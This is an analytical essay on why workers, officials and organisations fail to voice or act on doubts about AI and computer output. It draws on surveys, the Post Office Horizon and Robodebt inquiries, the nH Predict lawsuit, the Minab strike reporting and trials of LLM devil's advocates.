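The survey also found that employees who felt more strain at work reported more complacent use of AI (a correlation of 0.31, so strain accounts statistically for about a tenth of the variation). Because the survey measured both at a single point in time, the correlation is weak evidence that strain causes complacency. People under pressure may skip checks, but skipped checks also lead to mistakes, which cause strain. Some jobs may also involve both tight deadlines and a lot of AI.

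### Who is left to check

When a sender doesn't check AI output, the recipient may have to. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) surveyed almost 1,000 workers, and 187 of them (18.9%) described AI as moving work on to other people in this way. One complained that forwarding a polished but unverified draft "moves the work of catching errors onto me".

Warning colleagues that a text may contain AI errors doesn't necessarily help. Fourteen respondents objected to colleagues who send AI-generated text with a request to verify it, and one wrote that "it's as if they're subcontracting the work to ME!" The request does at least make it acceptable for the recipient to doubt the text. The objection is that the sender could have checked it first, and probably with less effort, since she knows what she asked for.

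When senders didn't say how they had handled AI output, recipients looked for signs that a person had paid attention to it, and trusted the sender less if they found none. Seventy-six people treated stock phrasing and formatting as a sign that nobody had reviewed the text. Such signs suggest carelessness but don't show whether the text is accurate, since a chatbot's summary with the wrong debt figure may read well and a clumsy summary may be right.

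Teams seem to use similar shortcuts when they assess output together. Hussain and Sveen (2026), in *Collective Sensemaking in Generative AI Contexts*, found that teams experiment with the tool repeatedly, rely on rough cues, ask whether an answer is plausible, and refine their view afterwards. The paper describes this evaluation as socially negotiated, so what counts as a good answer depends partly on what members say to one another. Checking for plausibility catches absurd answers, but it would miss $40 million of debt, an ordinary amount for a company to owe, unless the analyst said she remembered a different figure.

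We can't tell from complaints to researchers how often people raise the problem of an unchecked draft with the colleague who sent it. Some of the angriest respondents may have quietly fixed the errors and sent the draft back with thanks. The output would then be right, but the sender wouldn't learn about the errors and would have no reason to check the next draft.

### Fear of reporting harmful output

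In one widely publicised survey, reported in HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work*, 28% of employees had seen AI tools produce dangerously wrong, unethical or biased output at work. Three in ten felt unsafe telling their employer about harmful or unethical AI behaviour because they feared retaliation. But 90% of executives believed employees were comfortable raising concerns about AI.

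The figures come from WRITER, a company that sells AI agents to businesses. WRITER (2026) says it surveyed 1,200 senior executives and 1,200 employees with the research firm Workplace Intelligence between 17 December 2025 and 25 January 2026. All the employees already used generative AI at work, so the survey excluded anyone who had given up on it because of its errors. The sample breakdown in WRITER's *AI adoption in the enterprise* (2026) implies that half of these "employees" were managers. WRITER lists the United States, France and Germany as well as Britain, although HRreview describes the whole sample as British. WRITER's two accounts of the survey differ on the remaining countries.

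WRITER's press release doesn't include the 28% figure, the three-in-ten figure or the wording of the questions. Without that wording, "dangerously wrong, unethical or biased" could cover anything from a fatal dosage to a tactless job advertisement. The survey was also partly a publicity exercise. Workplace Intelligence's *Case Study* lists more than 100 press features among its business results. Seeking publicity doesn't make the figures false, but it favours questions that produce alarming answers.

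Even taken at face value, the figures don't show that employees stayed silent, despite HRreview's headline. The three in ten who were afraid to report harmful output are a share of all employees, not of those who had seen any. The two groups might not overlap at all, or nearly everyone who had seen harmful output might also be afraid to report it. If the two were unrelated, about 8% of employees would belong to both groups (0.28 × 0.30). Some of these people may have reported the problem despite their fear, while some employees who felt safe may have kept quiet because they expected nothing to happen.

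The contrast with the executives is also weaker than it looks. If three in ten employees feel unsafe, up to seven in ten may feel safe, so an executive who thinks employees are generally comfortable could be right about most of them. The 90% is a share of executives and doesn't measure how many employees each executive believed were comfortable. A better test would ask executives to estimate the share of their own staff who feel unsafe, and then ask those staff whether they do.

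In WRITER's survey, 29% of employees admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. Its examples of sabotage are putting company information into public tools, using unapproved tools and refusing to use AI. The first two are mostly covert, but a refusal can be open. An analyst who announced that she would no longer use the chatbot for debt figures because it had got one wrong might count as a saboteur. The 29% therefore includes some open resistance, but the survey can't show how much, or how much of it arose from doubts about the output.

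Staff who hear their managers talk in these terms have a reason to be careful. Three quarters of the executives called sabotage a serious threat, and 60% said they planned to lay off employees who can't or won't use AI. In Almog's experiment, workers relied on AI less when an evaluator could see it, which suggests they found relying on it embarrassing. At a company like the ones WRITER describes, people may worry more about seeming to resist AI. According to HRreview, the survey report warns that pressure to embrace AI may discourage people from raising problems if they fear looking hostile to innovation.

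### Beliefs about speaking up that teammates share

There is better evidence on silence in general. In *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate*, Knoll, Neves and colleagues studied "implicit voice theories", the beliefs people take for granted about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. One such belief is that nobody should raise a problem without proof or a clear solution. Another is that managers feel they own the current way of doing things and so take criticism of it as an attack.

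Both could keep the analyst from speaking up. She has only her memory of the report, which isn't proof. If her manager introduced the chatbot, pointing out its errors may also sound like criticism of his judgement.

Knoll and colleagues surveyed employees in Portugal, in industries such as hospitality, finance and health, and analysed answers from 696 people in 129 teams to see whether teammates hold similar beliefs. They found that 23% of the variation in beliefs was between teams. That figure would be 0% if the beliefs were purely personal and 100% if all teammates agreed perfectly. Teammates' beliefs were therefore somewhat alike, but most of the variation was between people in the same team.

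Some of that resemblance may come from the organisation rather than the team. The equivalent figure for organisations was 20%, and the sample averaged fewer than two teams per organisation, which makes the two hard to separate.

Respondents also rated how much fear of negative consequences and the feeling that nothing would change had kept them silent in the previous six weeks. In the decision rule h × g × V > c, fear raises what a person expects to lose by speaking (c), while a sense of futility puts the chance of being heard (h) near zero.

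Teams that rated their manager as more open reported less silence out of resignation and fear, with a stronger association for resignation (−0.75) than for fear (−0.49). People's own beliefs about the risks of speaking up were also associated with both kinds of silence. Beyond a person's own beliefs, teammates' beliefs were associated only with silence out of resignation (0.35). Silence out of fear was associated with the average belief across the whole organisation (0.63). If this holds up, a person with the same private beliefs would be more likely to stay silent out of resignation in a team where others think speaking up is inappropriate.

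The researchers propose a way this could happen. A colleague challenges the manager in a meeting, everyone sees the response, and they talk about it over lunch. After a few such episodes, they stop discussing whether to speak up because the answer seems obvious. A team could learn a rule about AI in the same way. If the first person who questions the chatbot's page gets a sigh and a glance at the clock, not holding up meetings over the chatbot may be the custom by the end of the month, and a newcomer would pick it up without being told.

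Everyone answered the survey only once, so the data can't show whether an unreceptive manager teaches a team that speaking up is pointless. People who already think so may rate any manager as unreceptive. Teammates may also hold similar beliefs because of who joined and who left the team. The researchers reached employees through managers who had agreed to take part, so the sample probably leaves out some of the worst cases.

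The measure of silence records how strongly a reason for silence applied, not how many doubts a person had or withheld. Someone who rarely notices problems and someone who raises every problem could both score low. The questions about beliefs also concerned managers, whereas the analyst may be more worried about her peers. The study did not cover AI, so it supports only the general point that beliefs about speaking up can be partly shared.

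### Two planning agencies with the same tool

Observation can show things that respondents wouldn't think to report, such as how the presentation of an output affects what people ask about it. *Knowing Enough to Be Dangerous* (Leonardi and Leavell, 2026) compares two regional planning agencies in the western United States that used the same AI-powered simulation, UrbanSim. The simulation models factors such as household moves and land prices to project how a policy might affect a region 20 years ahead, down to single plots of land. The study drew on 110 interviews and more than 72 hours of observation, and is described in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* (2026).

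At the agency the researchers call Ocean, planners using the tool showed the public detailed 3D graphics, stressed how fine-grained the data were, and used phrases like "this will happen". At the other agency, Mountain, planners used UrbanSim alongside other exploratory tools and preferred ordinary charts and graphs. They deliberately left out detail and kept discussions of what people wanted for the region separate from the modelling.

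The public at Ocean became emotionally absorbed in the simulated future and began to treat it as the real one. Since the future seemed settled, people no longer saw much need for an expert to interpret it. The planners presented to audiences that "neither understood nor cared about the role of the planners". At Mountain, people still distinguished the model from what might happen, and the planners kept their authority.

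UrbanSim gave highly speculative scenarios the same visual polish as more reliable ones, which made restraint difficult. Similarly, in a chatbot's summary, a wrong debt figure looks exactly like the correct revenue figure next to it, so readers have no more reason from the page to question one than the other.

Ocean's planners had made it harder for everyone, including themselves, to say "but we don't know that", because a planner who wanted to qualify a projection had to contradict a picture the agency had shown everyone. The analyst is in the same position when a colleague in her meeting says "the debt is $40 million". If he says "the chatbot makes it $40 million, and I haven't checked", she can add what she remembers without contradicting him.

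But the study was about experts' authority and how certain the future looked, not dissent. Mountain preserved uncertainty partly by limiting lay people's role in the modelling. Residents there may have been more aware that the projections could be wrong, but they had less opportunity to find a specific error. Keeping the planners' authority intact could also have made it harder to disagree with them.

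Two agencies are also too few to isolate the effect of presentation. Ocean and Mountain had different officials and politics, and the planners presumably chose their approach for reasons that could themselves have affected the public's response. The fieldwork does provide a plausible sequence of events, which a survey could not have supplied.

Withheld doubts are especially hard to observe. Suppose someone keeps back a doubt about AI output in one meeting out of 20. An observer who sat in on 72 meetings would be present for three or four of these withheld doubts, but she wouldn't notice them unless the doubter told her afterwards. Interviews help, but people report only the doubts they remember, and they are more likely to remember those that turned out to be right.

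### Clinicians and other experts who disagree with a tool

An expert with the authority to decide can reject an AI's output without disagreeing with anyone. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied professionals who used AI tools for medical diagnosis in three departments. In one department, the professionals regularly questioned the AI's results, relating them to their own knowledge. In the other two, they did not, and they left the AI's results out of their final decisions. Lebovitz and colleagues call this "unengaged" augmentation.

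Those two departments ran little risk of overreliance. But a clinician who simply ignores a result she disagrees with doesn't find out whether she or the tool was right, and neither do her colleagues. Each clinician then has to discover alone if the tool is often wrong about one kind of patient, and all of them lose the benefit if it is usually right. This form of silence is easy to overlook because it can happen without anyone feeling afraid, and patients may still get good care.

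Hospitals that want to know whether staff challenge an AI can often look up the share of its outputs that staff override, but this figure is of little use on its own. Staff will override 5% of outputs if the tool is wrong 5% of the time and they catch every error, but also if it is wrong 20% of the time and they act on only a quarter of its errors. A department that overrides 30% of outputs may have argued about every override or discussed none of them. To interpret the figure, a researcher needs to know how often the tool was wrong, who noticed, and whether they needed approval to override it.

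Approval matters most for staff who don't make the final decision. Cambridge Judge Business School gives an example from earlier research, not involving AI, on transport nurses who help doctors decide whether to move critically ill children to specialised hospitals. The nurses don't diagnose the child or decide on the transfer. They gather physiological data and observations, summarise them in a few numbers, and judge how much uncertainty to convey. If they sound too certain, doctors may accept a transfer too early, and if they don't sound certain enough, the child may wait too long for care.

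A nurse in this role can include a doubt in the summary without objecting to anything. If an AI produced the number instead, she would have to raise her doubt separately, and it would look like a challenge to a figure the doctor had already seen. No study seems to have tested this, but automating a summary could silence people even when their formal powers haven't changed.

Some experts have lost the power to overrule an AI's decisions but must still present them to clients. *Let me explain* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karacic, 2025), a comparative field study, examines how these experts maintain their authority, which depends on clients recognising and approving the decisions.

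An expert who thinks such a decision is wrong has little to gain by saying so in front of the client. She can't change it, and she may look either powerless or disloyal. Under the decision rule, she should keep quiet because her chance of being heard is zero, but the rule covers only the case in front of her. Her employer could still use her doubt, particularly if ten other experts share it about similar cases, and the client might want to appeal. For either to happen, she needs to tell someone other than the client, and that person has to act on what she says. Official inquiries into computer failures have found that people who are told don't always act.

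## Inquiries and incident records: doubts about computer output that went unheard

Courts and public inquiries can make organisations hand over minutes, messages and legal advice. Unlike survey answers, these documents date from the time of the events. If an expert could not change a computer's decision but put her doubt in an email, an inquiry may read it years later.

The two best-documented cases involve ordinary software, not AI. Horizon, the accounting system in Britain's post offices, kept track of cash and stock. Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover welfare payments, relied on little more than dividing a year's income by 26. People who doubted these systems had an advantage over people who doubt a chatbot, because records of each transaction or payslip could prove them right. They also had a disadvantage, because most people expect a computer to add up correctly, whereas chatbot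 users have usually seen chatbots make mistakes. The cases are still relevant to AI because they show how organisations treated doubters who couldn't see inside the system and had to convince people who had reasons not to investigate.

### What the Post Office told its postmasters

The Post Office began installing its Horizon accounting software in 1999. Postmasters, who run branches under contract, entered each transaction, and Horizon calculated how much cash the branch should have. Faults sometimes made that figure too high, so money seemed to be missing. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) estimates that UK courts convicted about 1,000 people on the basis of Horizon evidence. About 10,000 people are eligible to claim compensation.

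The Court of Appeal's *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021), a judgment on 42 of the convictions, explains how hard it was for postmasters to disagree with Horizon, which had no function for disputing a figure. A postmaster had to declare a completed statement of accounts at the end of each trading period before the branch could move on to the next. If cash was short, she had to pay in the difference or have it taken from her future income. She could phone a helpline, but the Post Office treated a shortfall as an undisputed debt even after she had challenged it.

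Some postmasters paid for losses they didn't believe were real. Others falsified their accounts to hide shortfalls they couldn't cover. Either way the accounts balanced, so to head office the postmaster would appear to agree with Horizon. Asch's students also had to give an answer, in their case aloud, but they didn't have to pay money if they disagreed with the majority.

Martin Griffiths, who ran a branch in Ellesmere Port, had growing shortfalls from about 2009. His family say the helpdesk made him feel he was the only person with this problem, and the inquiry notes that many postmasters made the same complaint. He became so depressed that he didn't respond when his sister told him about other postmasters with unexplained losses. He died by suicide in 2013.

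The postmasters spoke up, unlike people in pluralistic ignorance, who mislead one another by keeping quiet. But each spoke separately to the same organisation, and only that organisation could see how many had called. A postmaster who believes that no other branch has the problem has good reason to suspect her own arithmetic or her staff. Jacqueline McDonald's branch made 256 calls to the helpdesk about transactions and balancing in the period before the audit that led to her suspension. She later pleaded guilty to false accounting, and then to theft on her barrister's advice, and received an 18-month sentence. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

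Postmasters found one another in other ways. In 2009 a trade magazine reported on the problems, and postmasters formed a campaign group. About 555 of them eventually sued the Post Office together.

### Who knew about the faults

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry concludes that some employees of Fujitsu, which took over the company that built Horizon, discovered before the system's launch that it could show losses that had never happened. The inquiry also concludes that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known this. The Post Office nevertheless, for practical purposes, "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

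The inquiry has left the evidence about who knew what for later volumes. Williams (2026), in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, wrote in July that the remaining five volumes were still some months from completion, partly because he must first warn the people he criticises and consider their replies. Until then, the best evidence comes from the courts, particularly Mr Justice Fraser, who heard the postmasters' civil case. He found 25 bugs that could have affected branch accounts, and evidence that 22 of them had a lasting effect.

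His findings, which the Court of Appeal accepted, include several doubts that reached the right people. Around 2000, postmasters reported "phantom sales" that nobody had made. Royal Mail's own engineers visited one branch and saw the phantom transactions, but Fujitsu still blamed operator error. Having an ally made it much easier for Asch's subjects to resist the group. The postmasters, however, already believed what they had seen. They needed to persuade Fujitsu, and the engineers' support wasn't enough to do that.

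In 2010, staff from Fujitsu and the Post Office met to discuss a note about a bug affecting about 40 branches. Nobody had told the branches. The note set out three solutions and the risks of each. Correcting the figures at the counter might prompt questions about tampering. Refunding branches through the normal process "could potentially highlight to branches that Horizon can lose data". Writing off the loss had "moral implications", because some branches were owed money. Another risk listed in the note was that the bug might give branches "ammunition to blame Horizon for future discrepancies".

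The people who wrote this note had noticed an error and told their colleagues, but they kept it from the postmasters, who were paying for errors of this kind. People in the meeting disputed the computer's output, or at least knew full well that it was wrong. A researcher who counted only what people said to their own team would have missed their silence toward the postmasters.

Rod Ismay, the Post Office's head of product and branch accounting, wrote a report the same year that defended Horizon as robust. He considered an independent review and warned that the Post Office would have to disclose it in court. He wrote that any perception that the Post Office doubted its own systems would mean halting all criminal prosecutions and would raise questions about past ones. Ismay may have sincerely believed in Horizon, since he presented a review only as a way to reassure others. But even if he did,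 the more decisions an organisation has based on a system, the more it stands to lose by checking it. An investment firm that has relied on a chatbot for 500 valuations has a stronger motive to ignore the next doubt than a firm that has relied on it for five.

By 2013 the reluctance to investigate had become routine. When a postmaster reported a phantom cheque and mentioned going to his MP, a senior official advised against looking into it because "we have enough on with people asking us to look at things". According to one of the High Court's judgments in the *Post Office Group Litigation*, a Mrs Stubbs said her MP had been promised a full investigation. On the evidence at that trial, the investigation consisted of Fujitsu asserting that there was "nothing wrong with the kit".

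The Post Office also treated convictions as evidence that Horizon worked, and Ismay's report cited the record of prosecutions in support of the system. The *Approved Judgement between Roger Allen and Others and Post Office Limited*, from a later appeal, quotes the Court of Appeal's observation that each successful prosecution appeared to reinforce the system's reliability.

That reasoning was circular, and it could make a manager far too confident of someone's guilt. Suppose a manager thinks a defendant is 50% likely to be guilty, and courts convict 95% of guilty defendants. If courts also convict 90% of innocent ones, because the same Horizon figures count against both, a conviction should raise the manager's estimate only to 51%. A manager who assumes that courts convict just 5% of innocent defendants would raise it to 95%. A long list of convictions adds little if they all depend on the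 same software, just as agreement among three chatbots adds little if they all read the same damaged file.

### The presumption that computers work correctly

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who wanted to use computer evidence in an English criminal court to show that the computer was working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, concluded that section 69 "serves no useful purpose", according to the Law Gazette, and Parliament repealed it. According to Computer Weekly, the Commission recommended that courts instead presume a computer has worked correctly unless there is explicit evidence that it hasn't.

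Someone who doubts the computer therefore has to produce that evidence. For Horizon, most of it was in Fujitsu's fault logs and its record of every keystroke at every branch. The Post Office had a contractual right to this material, but Fraser heard nothing to suggest that it had disclosed the fault logs in any earlier case. Fujitsu could also change a branch's data without the postmaster's knowledge, and a transaction it inserted would look like the postmaster's own. The Court of Appeal said the Post Office "effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof" by treating every shortfall as a real loss and leaving defendants to prove otherwise.

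The presumption was only partly to blame. Contrary evidence can rebut it, and there was plenty, so full disclosure would have defeated it. The old rule might not have saved the postmasters either, if courts had accepted Fujitsu's assurance as proof that Horizon was working. The damage came from having the presumption while an organisation held the evidence and didn't disclose it. Ismay's warning shows how the two can interact, because an organisation that benefits from the presumption as long as there is no evidence of faults has a reason not to create any.

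The presumption appears to still be in force in late 2026. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for views on it that January. In September 2026 the government's website still listed this as a closed call for evidence, and Keir Starmer's government, which had issued it, had left office. There is no sign of a change in the law since.

Reform is difficult because so much evidence now comes from computers. In a press release, the UK government warned that making prosecutors prove that every device works correctly could slow down cases, including rape cases. It suggested that the law might treat text messages and social media posts differently from software-generated evidence, which would presumably include a chatbot's summary. But "working correctly" is an awkward test for AI. A chatbot that turns $400 million into $40 million may have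 no bug, so presuming that it worked as designed would be no reason to believe the figure.

### Robodebt: advice that stopped between departments

Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the income that people on benefits had reported to the government with their tax records. Benefits depend on income in each fortnight, but tax records give income for a whole year, so the scheme spread the year's income evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned $26,000 in the first half of the tax year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. She would seem to have earned $1,000 in every fortnight for which she truthfully reported nothing, and so to owe money.

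The Department of Human Services ran the payments and designed the scheme, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy. A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former judge, later traced who had objected.

Some doubts about robodebt arose before the scheme began. Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, writes that in 2014 Tenille Collins, an assistant director at Human Services, was concerned that the proposal was going forward without being tested with policy staff, lawyers or outsiders. Jason Ryman, a director there, shared her reservations but felt under time pressure to push it forward.

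Social Services learned of the idea in October 2014 and asked for legal advice. The advice in November was that income averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to the Australian legal magazine LSJ. The commission found no evidence that this advice reached Human Services at the time. SBS reported from the hearings that Human Services sought legal advice three times in 2015 but never asked outright whether averaging was lawful. Holmes said that Human Services sometimes asked about data matching and got no legal advice back, while Social Services had the advice and didn't pass it on.

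This looks like a hidden profile task with departments in place of students. Human Services had the plan, and Social Services had the advice that gave reason to drop it. Stasser and Titus's students could not know which facts the others lacked, but officials at Social Services could have asked whether Human Services had seen the advice. One official, a Mr Brown, told the commission that he had had concerns almost immediately. He thought further advice from the government's solicitor was unnecessary in 2014 because the internal advice was so decisive that it should have ended the proposal. If others thought the same, each could have assumed that the proposal had already been dropped.

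Lawyers Weekly reports that it happened again four years later, when Social Services received advice from the law firm Clayton Utz in August 2018 and did not disclose it. The commission found that this advice should have led Human Services to consult the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, before August 2019, when it finally did. In September the Solicitor-General advised that the government had no proper legal grounds for demanding debts based solely on averaging. Human Services then kept that advice from Social Services for six weeks, by which time almost five years had passed since the first warning.

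Social Services' former chief lawyer described the culture as "very siloed". Within a single team, one person has to raise a doubt and another has to listen. A doubt that has to pass from lawyers to policy staff and then to another department can be lost at each step. If each of three people passes on a warning 80% of the time, it arrives only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51).

Many of the people who doubted Robodebt had better grounds than the analyst has for her debt figure. Some had written legal advice, which should satisfy even a staff member who thinks nobody should raise a problem without proof. But that wasn't enough while the only people who had the advice couldn't stop the scheme.

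Macdonald also mentions anonymous public servants who felt silenced when they voiced concerns, some of whom left the public service. Such departures make a workplace look more confident than it is. If four people in an office of ten have doubts and two of them resign, the share of doubters falls from 40% to 25% even though nobody has changed their mind.

In its response, the Australian Government said that former ministers bore ultimate responsibility, but noted the commission's finding that checks within government should have stopped the scheme long before the Federal Court found it unlawful. It accepted all 56 of the commission's recommendations, some only in principle.

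### An algorithm's forecast as a target

Plaintiffs in a Minnesota lawsuit allege that an American health insurer did something close to punishing staff for each disagreement with a computer's figures, which neither the Post Office nor the Australian departments needed to do. The plaintiffs, who include the estate of Gene B. Lokken, are suing UnitedHealth Group and naviHealth over nH Predict, an AI program that forecasts how many days of care patients need after they leave hospital.

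The *Complaint* (2023) alleges that the companies set targets to keep nursing facility stays within 1% of the forecast, and that they disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated from the forecasts, even when a patient needed more care. It bases these claims on reporting by the news site STAT, and the *Amended Complaint* (2024) repeats them. In a statement carried by InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, UnitedHealth called the allegations unfounded and said that only medical directors make coverage decisions, not AI.

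If the alleged target applied to each patient, it would leave no room for judgement, because one per cent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours. If it applied to the average, an employee with 50 such patients would have 1,000 forecast days and could depart from the forecasts by ten days in total. She could give one patient ten extra days, but then she would have to hold the other 49 to their forecasts or offset any further extra days by shortening someone's stay.

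The company's denial and the plaintiffs' allegation could both be true. A medical director may make every decision but rely on a case that junior staff prepared with the forecast in mind. An employee who thinks a patient needs another week would then have to risk her job to let the director know. That would give employees a concrete reason to fear retaliation, as some say they do in surveys.

No court has decided whether any of this happened. Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* reports that a judge allowed two of the plaintiffs' claims to go forward. In March, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) addressed the plaintiffs' demand for internal documents. According to HMP Global's *It’s Getting Hot in Here for Payers* (2026), the order allows them to find out how the algorithm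 works and whether the company designed it to replace doctors' judgement, but doesn't settle who is right. The *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) shows that the two sides were still arguing in August about whether the companies could add a new defence. The case is about whether using nH Predict broke the terms of patients' insurance, so it could end without a ruling on how managers treated staff.

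### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). The Pentagon has investigated the strike, and members of Congress demanded in July that it release its findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). It had still not done so by 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026).

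Public knowledge of the strike therefore comes from the press. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that cites officials involved in the review. The officials blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staffing cuts as well as overreliance on AI, so the headline goes further than the evidence. Newsweek's account includes ignored warnings. Bloomberg also reported that Maven, a Palantir targeting system, had recommended the site. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026).

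If someone warned that this building was a school, a correct doubt went unheeded. But if the warnings were about old images or staff shortages in general, perhaps nobody doubted this particular target. The retired general David Petraeus said he believes a human made the final decision, but that wouldn't show whether anyone had doubted the target. Someone who approves a target may have had no doubts, kept doubts quiet, or dismissed a colleague's.

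### Where the doubts stopped

An error can go uncorrected because nobody notices it (step 1), because the person who notices it trusts the machine over their own judgment (2) or stays silent (3), because others ignore their warning (4), or because nobody can override the output (5). The table sorts the main doubts by step.

| Who had the doubt | What happened to it | Step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
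| Postmasters with unexplained shortfalls | The Post Office demanded the money, and Horizon had no way to dispute a figure | 4 and 5 | Court findings |
| Staff who discussed the 2010 Horizon bug | They did not tell the affected branches | 3, towards outsiders | Court findings |
| Collins and Ryman at Human Services | The proposal went ahead | 4 | Royal Commission |
| Lawyers advising Social Services in 2014 | No sign that the advice reached Human Services | 3, between departments | Royal Commission |
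| Staff working with nH Predict | Targets and dismissals allegedly discouraged departures from the forecast | 3 or 5 | Allegations, which the company denies |
| Anyone who doubted the Minab target | Unknown | Possibly 1 or 4 | Press reports on an unpublished review |

Some postmasters may also belong at step 2, if the helpdesk convinced them that they must have made a mistake.

These records mostly document organisations or departments staying silent towards outsiders. They contain hardly any cases like the analyst's meeting, where one person keeps a doubt from her colleagues. That doesn't mean such cases were rare, because a clerk who suspected Horizon and told nobody left no email for a judge to read.

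### What inquiries leave out

Governments set up inquiries after disasters, so the doubts in their reports are ones that failed to prevent a disaster. Suppose that staff across a country raise 1,000 well-founded doubts about computer output in a year. Managers act on 900 and ignore 100, and five of the ignored problems become scandals. All five inquiries will find that managers ignored a warning. Someone who read only those reports might conclude that managers ignore nearly every warning, when they ignore one in ten.

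Inquiries also seldom count false alarms. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry accepts that some shortfalls resulted from errors by postmasters or their staff. If the Post Office had believed every complaint, it would have written off some real losses, and a manager who had seen many mistaken complaints might reasonably have doubted the next one. But that justifies dismissing a complaint only where checking it is difficult. Fujitsu's keystroke record could have settled many disputes, but obtaining it took time and money, and the Post Office used less reliable management data instead. At Human Services, an official could have checked by asking a lawyer one direct question.

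Some failures are also more likely than others to lead to an inquiry. Horizon's victims had lost large sums, knew something was wrong and eventually found one another. An AI that overcharged a million people by £5 each might do more financial damage than many scandals without giving anyone enough reason to sue. A wrong debt figure that leads a firm to make a poor investment may also escape inquiry, because the firm's partners may blame the market.

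These cases show how an organisation can hold on to a wrong output for years, but not how often that happens or which kinds of organisation are most at risk. To find that out, a researcher would also need cases where people heeded the doubts. Fujitsu's fault logs might include some, since the company opened a record whenever the helpline referred a postmaster's problem to its investigators. A researcher could draw 200 of these records at random and find out how many led to a correction and how many of the affected branches heard about it. The sample would still leave out postmasters who covered shortfalls with their own money and never called the helpline.

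## Trials of remedies: making disagreement with AI easier

Inquiries show how doubts got lost in organisations, but not which changes would have prevented this, because a case like Robodebt can't be rerun under different rules. Experimenters, however, can run the same task with and without a remedy. They have added an AI that argues, given junior members a private channel, brought in AI facilitators, and changed the order in which people and the AI answer. Each remedy is meant to catch errors at one or more of the five steps where they can survive. None of these trials deals with the last step, where a team agrees that the output is wrong but can't override it.

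A remedy can also do harm if it merely makes people suspicious of the AI, because they will then reject right answers along with wrong ones. When the AI is usually right, most objections to it are mistaken. Only some of the trials can detect this harm, because the others gave people no AI answer to accept or reject.

### An AI that argues against the AI

Groups sometimes ask one member to play devil's advocate by arguing against whatever the others favour. If nobody has noticed an error, or whoever noticed it trusts the AI over their own judgement, a counterargument might make people look again. But people who play this role often argue weakly for a view they don't hold, and they may feel less accepted by the group. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) used a chatbot as the devil's advocate instead in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate*.

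The researchers asked 350 people, mostly in groups of three, to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend. Each person first made a prediction alone and then saw one from an AI called RiskComp. The group discussed the case in a chat room, everyone predicted again, and the majority prediction became the group's decision. The researchers deliberately left Black defendants with fewer than ten previous offences out of RiskComp's training data. Among the cases the groups worked on, RiskComp predicted correctly for 37.5% of those defendants and 62.5% of the others.

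Of the 120 groups, 24 had no devil's advocate and the rest had one of four versions, all running on GPT-3.5. Two versions opposed RiskComp's prediction, and two opposed the view most members started with. In each pair, one version posted three short criticisms at the start and then stopped, while the other took part throughout. The interactive version that opposed RiskComp classified every message as analysis, a question or neither. It then challenged only analysis from members it classified as agreeing with RiskComp.

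This was the only version that made groups significantly more accurate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, or at most 7 percentage points, which is about half a case out of the eight that each group judged. It was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). Even if none of the four versions had any effect, the chance that at least one would differ this much from the control could be as high as about one in six.

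None of the versions significantly reduced overreliance, and none led groups to reject more of RiskComp's right answers. Groups accepted more of its right answers with the version that criticised RiskComp only at the start, though the increase was not quite significant (p = 0.062). That version's criticisms may have been so weak that RiskComp looked better by comparison, but this is a guess, and the result may be due to chance.

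Groups with an interactive devil's advocate that argued against RiskComp wrote about 200 more words than groups without a devil's advocate, but this may or may not mean they dissented more. The paper's measures don't include how many members disagreed with RiskComp and never said so. Someone could count them using the same data, which include each member's first prediction and the full chat.

Members of the most accurate groups rated their own performance lowest, and rated the usefulness of what their teammates told them at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4 in groups without a devil's advocate. An employer who judged these tools by how staff rated their team's work might therefore drop the only one that helped. Participants still rated the interactive versions of the chatbot as better in quality than those that spoke only at the start, though some lost patience when it repeated itself or asked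 about facts that nobody had.

The chatbot versions that opposed the majority had no clear effect on accuracy or reliance. Chiang and colleagues suggest that these versions may have argued unconvincingly or hurt the group's confidence. The design was also flawed because, when most members disagreed with RiskComp, the chatbot argued against the doubters, unlike a dissenting AI in a panel of advisers, which takes the doubter's side.

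A chatbot that always objects also provides no evidence about whether the AI is wrong. In the five-member team, one member's honest disagreement lowers the chance that the AI is right from 80% to 63%, while an objection made every time leaves it at 80%. The chatbot can help only by raising a point people had missed or by getting someone with a real doubt to speak.

### Speaking for a junior member

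A junior member who disagrees with three seniors may have good reason to keep a real doubt to herself. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways for an AI to help her, with 96 Koreans in 24 groups of four.

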